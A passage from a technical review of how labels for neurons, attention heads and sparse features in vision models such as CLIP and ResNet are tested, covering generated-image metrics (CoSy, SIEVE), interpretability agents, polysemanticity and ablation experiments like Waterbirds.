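| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 (scenes) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 (scenes) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect has the larger mean activation difference on five. Kopf and colleagues note that the benchmark may favour INVERT on AUC because INVERT also uses AUC to choose its labels.

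MILAN's scores are close to chance. It often produces descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong, too vague to draw, or both. The same problem affects the early layers of ResNet-18, where all the methods scored lower. Neurons there tend to respond to simple visual properties, which are hard to describe or to generate in isolation.

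### Labels that are too narrow

Both of CoSy's scores are among the metrics that later failed the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, who call CoSy's AUC "inverse AUC." Both failed the missing-labels test, which means they often can't detect that a label is too narrow.

For example, suppose a neuron responds equally to every breed of dog, and the label is "beagle". About 11.8% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a generated beagle activates the neuron more strongly than the other 88.2% of control images do and, on average, more strongly than half of the dog images do. The AUC is $0.882+0.118/2\approx 0.94$. The correct label "dog" gets the same AUC and mean activation difference, because generated dogs activate the neuron no more than generated beagles do. The label "animal" would score lower, because many of the generated images would show birds or fish.

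Oikarinen and colleagues explain in an appendix why tests with generated images still use AUC and the mean activation difference. Some control images show the concept but are counted as lacking it, and a metric that is sensitive to missing labels would penalise a correct label for them. These images hardly affect AUC and the mean activation difference, which they consider desirable for this kind of data. But the same insensitivity lets labels that are too narrow pass, so they advise against relying on these two metrics alone.

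They suggest using generated images to measure only precision, and existing images, judged by people or a model, to measure recall. One can then combine the two measures into an F1 score, as earlier work on language models did, so that each covers what the other misses. Alternatively, a separate model could estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the control images. This would supply the missing labels but add the model's own errors.

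CoSy is still in use with its original scores. For example, *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method, uses it as a benchmark.

### SIEVE and the activation rate

CoSy scores finished labels, whereas Ji and colleagues made the test part of the labelling process. Their method, SIEVE, has three stages:

1. **Select.** For each neuron, divide the 99th percentile of its activations on the probe dataset by their median. Keep the neuron only if this ratio exceeds a threshold (10 in the main experiments), which indicates that it responds much more strongly to some images than to most. Then take its 20 most activating images.
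2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each image to the active region and group similar crops into clusters. For each cluster, use CLIP to find the two texts in a candidate pool that fit it best.
3. **Verify.** Generate images from each text and calculate the activation rate.

The activation rate is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. If $G$ is the set of generated images and $T_k$ is the activation that only the top 1% of probe images exceed, the rate is

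$$\text{AR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbb{1}\left[a_k(g)>T_k\right]$$

In one example, two candidate labels for a ResNet-18 neuron came from its top images. The activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for "small round beards", so the second label is probably wrong. A person looking at pictures of curly-haired dogs might have accepted both.

The activation rate is a form of precision, so it too can be high when a label is too narrow. Its fixed threshold also lowers the scores of correct labels for common concepts. For example, with ImageNet as the probe dataset, only 1% of the images can exceed the threshold for the neuron that responds equally to all dogs, but 11.8% show dogs. If generated dogs activate the neuron about as much as real ones, only about 8% of them will exceed the threshold, even though "dog" is exactly right.

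On the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.29% for SIEVE and 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods. They also measured the rate with parts of SIEVE removed:

| Stages in use | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| None of the three below | 45.57% |
| Clustering and verification | 77.90% |
| Selection and verification | 81.52% |
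| Selection and clustering | 72.87% |
| All three | 86.29% |

Removing verification has the largest effect, but part of this comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the result. They take the mean activation rate over all hypotheses, discard every hypothesis below it, and report the mean of the rest. Unless all the rates are equal, this raises the result even if no label improves. For example, if the rates were spread evenly between 46% and 100%, their mean would be 73%. Discarding the lower half would raise it to 86.5%, almost exactly the reported increase.

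Ji and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the other methods' labels in the same way. If they didn't, it is fairer to compare CLIP-Dissect's 57.91% with SIEVE's score without verification, 72.87%. The gap is then 15 points instead of 28, and some of it may come from SIEVE leaving out neurons without a clear preference.

Results from the output layer, where the correct labels are known, also suggest a smaller difference between SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect. Ji and colleagues measured how close each method's labels were in meaning to the class names. SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787 when the candidate labels were common English words. CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 0.794 to 0.785, when the candidates were Broden's concepts.

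Discarding weak hypotheses is still sensible, since no label is usually better than a wrong one. But reporting how many were discarded would make the result easier to interpret. Ji and colleagues also use the same activation rates to filter the hypotheses and to score the rest, so some labels pass because their generated images happened to activate the neuron. Generating new images for the final score would remove this advantage.

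SIEVE's figures are also hard to reconcile with CoSy's. Ji and colleagues report an activation rate of 46.10% for MILAN's labels on ResNet-50. If 46% of generated images activate a neuron more strongly than 99% of natural images do, the AUC must be at least 0.455, even if all the other generated images rank at the very bottom. Kopf and colleagues measured 0.44 for MILAN on the same layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The two teams may have used different versions of MILAN or tested different neurons. Filtering MILAN's labels would also raise its activation rate. A score from one of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ran it.

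### Minimal pairs

Generated images usually contain more than the property the label names. A text-to-image model given "zebra", CLIP-Dissect's label for the probable stripe detector, would draw zebras with stripes, so the wrong label would pass both CoSy and SIEVE. Testing whether the component detects zebras or stripes requires a minimal pair, two images that differ in a single property. Editing is a convenient way to make one because it can leave the rest of the image unchanged.

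The table shows two such pairs for this neuron, with invented activations.

| Image | Shows a zebra | Shows stripes | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in a field | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| The same zebra with a plain coat | Yes | No | 1 |
| Striped sofa | No | Yes | 8 |
| The same sofa in a plain fabric | No | No | 0 |

Removing the stripes lowers the activation by 8 in both pairs, and the striped sofa activates the neuron almost as much as the zebra does. The neuron therefore responds to stripes. With $n$ pairs, where $x_i^{+}$ has the property and $x_i^{-}$ doesn't, the average effect of the property is

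$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a_k(x_i^{+})-a_k(x_i^{-})\right]$$

Pairs also remove a weakness in CoSy, which compares generated images with natural photographs, so the two groups differ in style as well as content. A feature for video-game graphics, like the one Dreyer and colleagues found in CLIP, might respond to the smooth look of generated images whatever they show, and almost any label would then score well. If both images in a pair come from the same generator, they share that look, so it can't explain a difference in the feature's response. Scoring a few unrelated labels on the same component would reveal the problem.

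Editing can also change more than it should. An edit meant to remove a zebra's stripes may turn the animal into a white horse, changing its species as well as its pattern. Someone therefore has to check that each edit changed only the intended property.

### Agents that run the experiments

Designing pairs by hand takes time, and the right pair depends on the result of the previous one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a system that automates the process. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to describe a component. GPT-4V writes short programs that call a set of tools to retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the component most, generate new images, edit existing ones and record the activations. It then revises its hypothesis and runs further experiments. In one experiment it compared a bow tie on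 a pet with a bow tie on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse.

CoSy and SIEVE used image classifiers (and, in CoSy's case, DINO, which learns from images without labels), but Rott Shaham and colleagues included CLIP. They took 100 units each from a ResNet-152 classifier, DINO and a convolutional version of CLIP, and compared the labels from MAIA with those from MILAN. For a quarter of the units, human experts wrote labels as well, using the same tools as MAIA. The test of these labels had four steps:

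1. For each label, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly and seven for unrelated, neutral images.
2. The prompts from all three sources go into one pool of 42.
3. For each label, another instance of GPT-4 selects the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the average activations of the two groups show how well the label predicts the unit's behaviour.

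The shared pool can expose a label that is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If another method detected the response to dogs, the pool contains prompts about dogs, and GPT-4 may choose these as neutral images for the "trains" label. The unit's strong response would then count against that label. But if no method detected the response to dogs, the pool would probably contain no prompts about them, and the narrow label would pass.

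MAIA's labels led to higher activations than MILAN's on all three networks, and often did about as well as the experts' labels. This is evidence that labels for CLIP's neurons can predict how they respond to new images. But the test mainly ranks labelling methods and doesn't set a standard that each label must meet. For CLIP, it covers only neurons in a convolutional version, not the attention heads or sparse features of the transformer versions. Rott Shaham and colleagues add that MAIA still needs human guidance because it is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from a few images.

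*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor that addresses the confirmation bias by testing its own conclusions. For example, after concluding that a model recognises teddy bears by their educational setting, SAIA generates one set of images of teddy bears in such settings and another set of teddy bears elsewhere. If the model's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA revises the conclusion and starts again. Both sets show the object itself, but they aren't strict minimal pairs because other details vary between images.

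Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds less when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted these models' scores better than descriptions from a MAIA-style agent without the self-test. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model behind SAIA is biased toward familiar associations.

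Tests of CLIP with SAIA also showed that the model's scores for "scientist" depend on a traditional laboratory setting. These are CLIP's final similarity scores, so the result doesn't identify which component is responsible. The same approach should work for a single component if its activation is used in place of the similarity score.

This kind of testing takes many resources, which limits how many components an agent can test. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider it too resource-intensive to run on every feature of a sparse autoencoder, so they first select the few dozen features that a classification task needs and have an agent name only those. They still want a person to check the names.

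### Errors from the image generator

All of these tests assume that the generator draws the concept correctly. It may fail on concepts that were rare or missing in its training data, and a correct label would then get a low score. Some properties are also hard to specify in a prompt. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a similar test on neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, many of which respond only to edges at a particular angle. The text-to-image model could not draw edges at a given neuron's preferred angle, so the researchers rotated every generated image through a full circle.

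Even well-drawn images may affect a network differently than photographs do. Kopf and colleagues found that generated images activated output neurons slightly more than real images of the same class did. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports the opposite for hidden neurons. In one test with a ResNet classifier and Stable Diffusion, 38 of 64 neurons had lower average activations on the generated images, as did 17 of the 20 that the study calls confirmed neurons. A low activation rate can therefore reflect the style of the images rather than a mistake in the label.

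The problem is larger when the network processes images unlike those the generator was trained on. Ji and colleagues found that SIEVE's activation rate was 84.40% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes but 75.45% for one trained on satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell from 56.90% to 43.16%. The generated images differed visibly from real satellite images in perspective and texture. Some of the drop may also come from worse labels, because CLIP has to match texts to unfamiliar images when it proposes the hypotheses. The activation rate alone isn't enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

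Generators also add things that usually accompany a concept. A prompt such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" is likely to produce street scenes with Korean signs. If head 11 of CLIP responded only to Korean lettering, these images would still make the label "Geo-locations" look correct. A better test would edit one street scene to make a version with Korean signs and a version with German signs, and would also compare views of Seoul with and without lettering. As with any test of a head, the tester would first have to choose a number to measure.

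Showing that a component responds to X does not show that it responds only to X. A neuron that detects both dog faces and cupcakes would pass a test with generated dog faces, and the tester would have no reason to try cupcakes. SAIA had the same difficulty with five test models that responded to either of two attributes, such as wooden benches or benches on a beach. It found both attributes in only one of the five, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first. When a model responded only to both attributes together, SAIA found them in four cases out of five.

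## Components that respond to several unrelated things

A polysemantic component can respond to several things and still show only one of them in its most activating images.

### Why neurons share concepts

A layer with $d$ neurons produces a vector with $d$ coordinates, so it has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. The layer can represent more than $d$ concepts if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this with small networks, including one that stores five concepts in two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, where one concept's presence distorts the readings for others.

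In a simple case, a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 |

A later layer can measure each concept by taking the inner product of the two activations with that concept's direction. If only A is present, the result is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative results to zero removes the error. If A and B are both present, both of their results fall to 0.5. Such errors are rare when the concepts are rare. If each concept appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the reason rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition.

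Neuron 1 responds to both A and C because neither direction lines up with its axis. It responds almost three times as strongly to A, so its top images would all show A.

Neurons may also become polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a layer has more neurons than concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives two further causes, noise and training penalties that encourage sparse activity.

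### What the top images leave out

According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), people usually find polysemantic neurons by noticing distinct groups among the images that activate a neuron most strongly. It gives the example of a neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots.

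This only works if both meanings produce similarly strong activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an ImageNet classifier whose top images show snow and skiing, while many of its lower activations come from dogs and similar animals. The pattern also occurs in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, in a Llama model, a neuron's activations for different concepts form bell-shaped distributions with limited overlap.

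To measure how much the lower activations matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time. They recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images included | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
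| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN bases its descriptions on the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect on the top 100. Each of these images contributes more than average to the effect, but there are too few to account for much of it. However, the measure ignores the direction of each change, so many tiny changes can add up to a large share. The figures therefore don't show that every low activation is meaningful.

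### A worked example

In an invented example, a neuron responds strongly to umbrellas and moderately to tractors. These are its (also invented) activations on a probe dataset of 10,000 images:

| Image | Number of images | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, fully visible | 100 | 9 |
| Umbrella, partly hidden | 20 | 4 |
| Tractor | 380 | 4 |
| Anything else | 9,500 | 0 |

The top 100 images all show umbrellas, so most labelling methods would probably choose "umbrella". But 95% of the moderate activations come from tractors. The next table shows how both labels score, assuming that generated images activate the neuron as real ones do and that any activation above zero counts as active.

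| Test | "umbrella" | "tractor" |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 images that fit the label | 20 | 0 |
| AUC with generated images (CoSy) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Activation rate (SIEVE) | 0.83 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| IoU | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Correlation | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The label "umbrella" passes the first four tests because none of them checks what else activates the neuron. It fails on recall because only 120 of the 500 images that activate the neuron show an umbrella.

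IoU reveals the problem only with a suitable cut-off. If only the top 1% of images counted as active, the IoU for "umbrella" would rise to 0.83. Correlation needs no cut-off, but strong activations influence it more than weak ones, so "umbrella" gets a fairly high 0.74 and scores above "tractor". A tester who relied on correlation alone might accept "umbrella" and miss that the component also responds to tractors.

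SIEVE's verification would reject even the label "tractor" if someone proposed it. No tractor image activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do, so the activation rate for tractors is zero.

### Tracing CLIP's neurons through later heads

The neurons in CLIP's vision transformer are harder to study because they add almost nothing useful directly to the final representation. Ablating a single neuron doesn't reveal much, since other neurons encode the same concept and can compensate. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) instead measured a neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the final representation through later attention heads.

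Suppose neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has activation $p_i(I)$ on token $i$. It adds $p_i(I)\,w$ to that token's vector, where $w$ is a fixed vector of output weights. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ multiplies this by its attention weight $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ and by its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, and adds the result to the class token. Applying the projection $P$ and summing over all later heads and all tokens gives the second-order effect:

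$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_i\big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w\big)$$

The second bracket doesn't depend on the image, so each later head sends the neuron's contribution in a fixed direction, and only the mixture of these directions changes from image to image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies a related analysis to convolutional CLIP models and finds that a small set of neuron-head pairs contributes very strongly to the output.

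In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron had a significant second-order effect on less than 2% of images. They approximated this effect by a single direction $r$:

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x(I)\,r+b$$

Here $b$ is the average effect, $x(I)$ depends on the image, and $r$ is the direction in which the neuron's largest effects vary most. Replacing the second-order effects of a whole layer's neurons with these approximations barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. But the single direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in the one layer for which this figure is reported, so the approximation omits much of the variation in the neurons' effects, which ImageNet classification barely depends on.

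Since $r$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, they could then approximate it by a weighted sum of the vectors for texts from a candidate pool. With common English words as the pool, the first four texts for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" (a type of car). With image descriptions, the first four for the same neuron mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity caricature and a Bullmastiff's neck folds.

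A mixed list like this doesn't prove that the neuron has several meanings. Motorhomes, yachts and cabriolets are all leisure vehicles, so the words could be approximating one concept that the pool has no word for. The list also shows only the first four of 128 texts, and a sum of that many texts can fit a direction well even if some of them mean nothing on their own. The images are better evidence because Gandelsman and colleagues selected them by the size of the neuron's effect, without using the texts. The images for this neuron include both cars and boats.

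Neurons that respond to several unrelated things also affect CLIP's predictions. Gandelsman and colleagues took the neurons most relevant to a choice between two classes and generated images of one class that also contained other things named in those neurons' text descriptions. CLIP chose the wrong class for about 5% to 23% of the images, depending on the classes, compared with at most about 1% when the neurons were chosen at random. The test combined descriptions from 100 neurons, so it supports the descriptions as a group more than those of any particular neuron.

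### Several labels for one neuron

One remedy is to give a neuron more than one label. SIEVE does this by clustering the images that activate the neuron most strongly. A version of Describe-and-Dissect by Bai and colleagues keeps several candidate descriptions unless CLIP rates them as near-duplicates. Both methods start from the top images, so they can separate dog faces from cupcakes if both appear there, but they would miss tractors that activate the neuron too weakly to be included.

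La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, group a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. To label each range, they search for the logical formula of three concepts with the highest IoU. One neuron in an image classifier got labels about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Different labels don't always mean unrelated concepts, since another neuron's labels describe streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises.

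La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. They warn that this judgement is subjective. It also depends on how one treats the lowest activation range, where 93% of neurons got generic labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the method also gives to untrained networks. IoU can't be used to identify these uninformative labels, because average IoU was highest in the lowest range (0.27) and lowest in the highest range (0.09). Ji and colleagues likewise object that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations.

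With five ranges and three concepts each, a neuron's description contains fifteen concepts. Oikarinen and Weng consider this hard to understand and propose a single weighted sum, which they call a linear explanation:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

The explanation predicts the activation on image $x$ from the probability that each concept $c_i$ is present. For the invented neuron, the predictions of "8.2 × umbrella + 4 × tractor" would have a correlation of 0.98 with the activations. Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the probe images, use at most ten concepts, and stop adding concepts when the fit no longer improves enough. They then test the explanation on images they didn't use for fitting, using a separate model to estimate which concepts are present.

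In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single labels. For one vision transformer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.05.

A stricter test replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how well this preserves the network's results. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. On ResNet-50, linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02. A longer description can therefore predict activations much better and still leave out most of the neuron's effect on the output. These results come from image classifiers and may differ for CLIP's neurons.

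### Do sparse features have single meanings?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate a layer's concepts so that one label per feature is enough. To measure whether this works in CLIP, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score. They rescale a component's activations to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde{a}_n$ for image $n$, and use DINOv2 to calculate the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the component:

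$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported values only make sense with the weighted average shown here. A feature for close-ups of koalas scores 0.9. The table gives results for the output of a large CLIP model, using a Matryoshka autoencoder and two models to judge similarity.

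| Components | Average, judged by DINOv2 | Average, judged by CLIP | Highest, judged by DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Same number of sparse features | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 64 times as many | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The best features are very consistent, but the average consistency score is far below the koala feature's. Adding features raises the average only up to a point, and the gain looks smaller when similarity is measured with CLIP.

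The "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of CLIP's image representation, not the MLP units that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. Their near-zero scores may also be partly due to the rescaling. If a coordinate varies smoothly around its average, most images get a medium weight after rescaling, so the score is close to the average similarity of all pairs, whatever the top images show. The scores of the original coordinates are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Most activations of the sparse features, by contrast, are zero, so only the images that activate a feature count towards its score.

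Pach and colleagues checked the score against people's judgements. Raters saw the top 16 images of two components and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score 79% of the time overall. Agreement rose from 56% when the two components had close scores to over 90% when the scores were far apart. This supports the score as a measure of how similar the top images look, but the raters never saw images that activated the components only moderately.

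A feature with only one meaning can also get a low score. For example, a feature for stripes could score low because a striped sofa looks very different from a zebra.

Autoencoders that allow fewer active features score higher but reconstruct less of the representation. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the reconstruction captured 31.3% of the variance. With 50, the score was 0.07 and the reconstruction captured 74.9%. Some of the gain in clarity therefore comes from leaving out information.

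### One concept spread over many features

Making an autoencoder larger can split a feature into several narrower ones. This can be useful, as when a feature for "bank" splits into "investment bank" and "river bank" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It's less useful when a "dog" feature splits into features for different groups of dogs.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model of splitting in which the narrower features keep the original feature's direction, but each activates on a different subset of its inputs. Discover-then-Name labels a feature by its direction, so it would label every feature split from a dog feature "dog". That label would be correct as an output claim but too broad as an input claim, because each feature stays inactive for most dogs.

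Splitting can raise the monosemanticity score because pictures of beagles resemble each other more than pictures of dogs in general do. Pach and colleagues also compared the top 16 images of 12,278 features and found only 20 pairs of features whose top images overlapped by more than half. This rules out widespread duplication but not splitting, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as producing features that barely overlap.

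A related fault is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature also represents the general concept there. Suppose every beagle image contains a "dog" direction $w_1$ and a "beagle" direction $w_2$, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Separate features for the two would have a total activation of 2, while a single unit-length feature along $w_1+w_2$ can represent the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. Training that penalises total activation therefore favours the combined feature, and the "dog" feature then does not activate on beagles. Its top images would still all show dogs, so only a test that includes beagles would reveal that it misses them.

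Researchers have mostly measured these faults in language models. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a common test that uses features that detect a word's first letter and counts a feature as split if adding other features noticeably improves detection. In similar spelling tests, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser autoencoders. Rates for visual concepts in CLIP could be quite different, since a spelling test has a clear right answer for every word and categories such as "dog" have less definite subdivisions.

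### Can an attention head have one label?

A neuron adds one fixed vector to a token, at varying strength, but an attention head can write in many directions. In many CLIP heads, the five strongest pairs of directions that Gentile and colleagues found in the weights share a theme. For example, one head has separate directions for letters such as "C", "M" and "S", but "letters" is still a reasonable label for the whole head.

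A head label such as "colours" names a property that varies, whereas a neuron's label usually names one value of a property, such as "red". A neuron labelled "red" should be active on red things, while the output of a head labelled "colours" should change when the colour changes and stay nearly the same when only something else does. A tester could check this with edited images, without reducing the head's output to one number. They would measure how far the output vector moves when a car changes from red to blue, then compare this with how far it moves when the car becomes a van of the same colour.

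Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten sparse features most associated with each head of GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. Heads in CLIP's last layers may be more specialised, but the shared themes reported by Gentile and colleagues cover only the five strongest directions. The other directions could do unrelated tasks on images where those five contribute little.

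A single label can be right for some heads if it names a property and comes with the share of the output's variance that the property explains. Without that share, readers can't tell whether a label such as "colours" covers most of what the head does or just its largest part. Ablating (removing) a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, the result then shows that the head matters but not which function it serves.

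## Removing labelled components to test their labels

Images made to fit a label can show what activates a component, but not whether the model uses that component. To test that, researchers remove the component and check which tasks the model does worse on.

### What a label predicts

If the label is right and the model relies on the component, removing the component should lower accuracy on tasks that need the concept and barely change accuracy on other tasks. Removal should raise accuracy where the concept is a spurious cue, an image property that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't a valid reason for it. The table shows the expected effects for four labels on four tasks.

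| Label of the removed component | Name the country | Read the word on a sign | Tell a red car from a blue one | Tell waterbirds from landbirds on misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "locations" | Falls | No change | No change | Rises |
| "letters" | May fall | Falls | No change | No change |
| "colours" | No change | No change | Falls | May fall |
| "animals" | No change | No change | No change | Falls |

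Some cells outside the diagonal can't be zero even if every label is right, because Korean lettering helps to identify Korea, for example, and plumage helps to identify birds.

Each row shows whether a component's effect is selective. The columns matter too, because some tasks suffer whatever one removes. If $D_{h,t}$ is the drop in accuracy on task $t$ after removing component $h$, and $t_h$ is the task that its label points to, a simple measure of selectivity over $T$ tasks is

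$$S_h=D_{h,t_h}-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t\neq t_h}D_{h,t}$$

Accuracy drops measured in percentage points are hard to compare between tasks. Losing five points means losing a quarter of the correct answers if accuracy was 20%, but only about a twentieth if it was 95%. The label must also be specific enough that the test could contradict it. If the label is "objects", removing the component should lower accuracy on almost any image-classification task, so a drop is weak evidence for the label.

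### The Waterbirds experiment

The best-known test of this kind uses Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto water or land backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues took all the heads they had labelled by hand as "geolocation" or "image-location" and replaced their direct effects with averages.

Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

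| Model | Intact | Location heads removed | Best of five random draws | Total gain | Gain beyond the random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Only the gain in the last column can be credited to the labels, because random heads produced the rest without any label. The labels' share is 44% of the gain for ViT-B, 60% for ViT-L and all of it for ViT-H. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best of five random draws, so the true share could be higher.

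It could also be lower, because neither the main text nor the appendix states how many location heads were removed. If there were more than ten, the location heads had an advantage over the random draws that has nothing to do with their labels. The count depends on how many texts with place names the annotator required to call something a location head. In the published top-five texts for layer 21 of ViT-L, two heads have place names in all five, two have them in three and one has them in two.

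The appendix also gives the accuracy for each group before and after removal:

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

These figures are better evidence than worst-group accuracy alone, which can rise simply because CLIP predicts "landbird" more often. That shift raises accuracy for landbirds on water but lowers it for waterbirds. In ViT-L, accuracy improved for both groups with misleading backgrounds and barely changed for the other two, so a shift towards one answer can't explain the result. In ViT-H, such a shift may explain part of the result, since accuracy fell by 7.5 points for waterbirds on water and rose for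 both groups of landbirds.

Another measure of the background's influence is a bird's accuracy on the matching background minus its accuracy on the misleading one. Removing the heads shrank this gap from 47.1 to 22.0 points for landbirds in ViT-L and eliminated it for waterbirds in ViT-B. So the removed heads carry a large part of the background's influence, but in most cases much of it still reaches the answer through other parts of the model. Gandelsman and colleagues don't give group figures for the random draws, so it's unclear whether removing random heads also narrows the gap.

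This experiment tests only one label on one task, so it can't distinguish "geolocation" from "water in the background". Identifying the country where a photo was taken would test "geolocation" more directly.

### Removing heads by score and by label

Madasu and colleagues ran such a test as part of a larger study. They removed heads from six CLIP models by setting the heads' attention weights to zero, and measured the effect on classification, video retrieval and social bias. In most of their experiments, they compared heads that had a Concept Consistency Score (CCS) of 5 with heads that scored 0 or 1.

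Removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing the low-scoring heads in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and classification dataset. But the high-scoring group was always larger, with 10 heads against 4 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 21 against 3 in the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14. Madasu and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random heads, which on average reduced accuracy less than removing the high-scoring ones.

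The LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 fits the pattern least well:

| Dataset | Intact | 13 high-scoring heads removed | 6 low-scoring heads removed |
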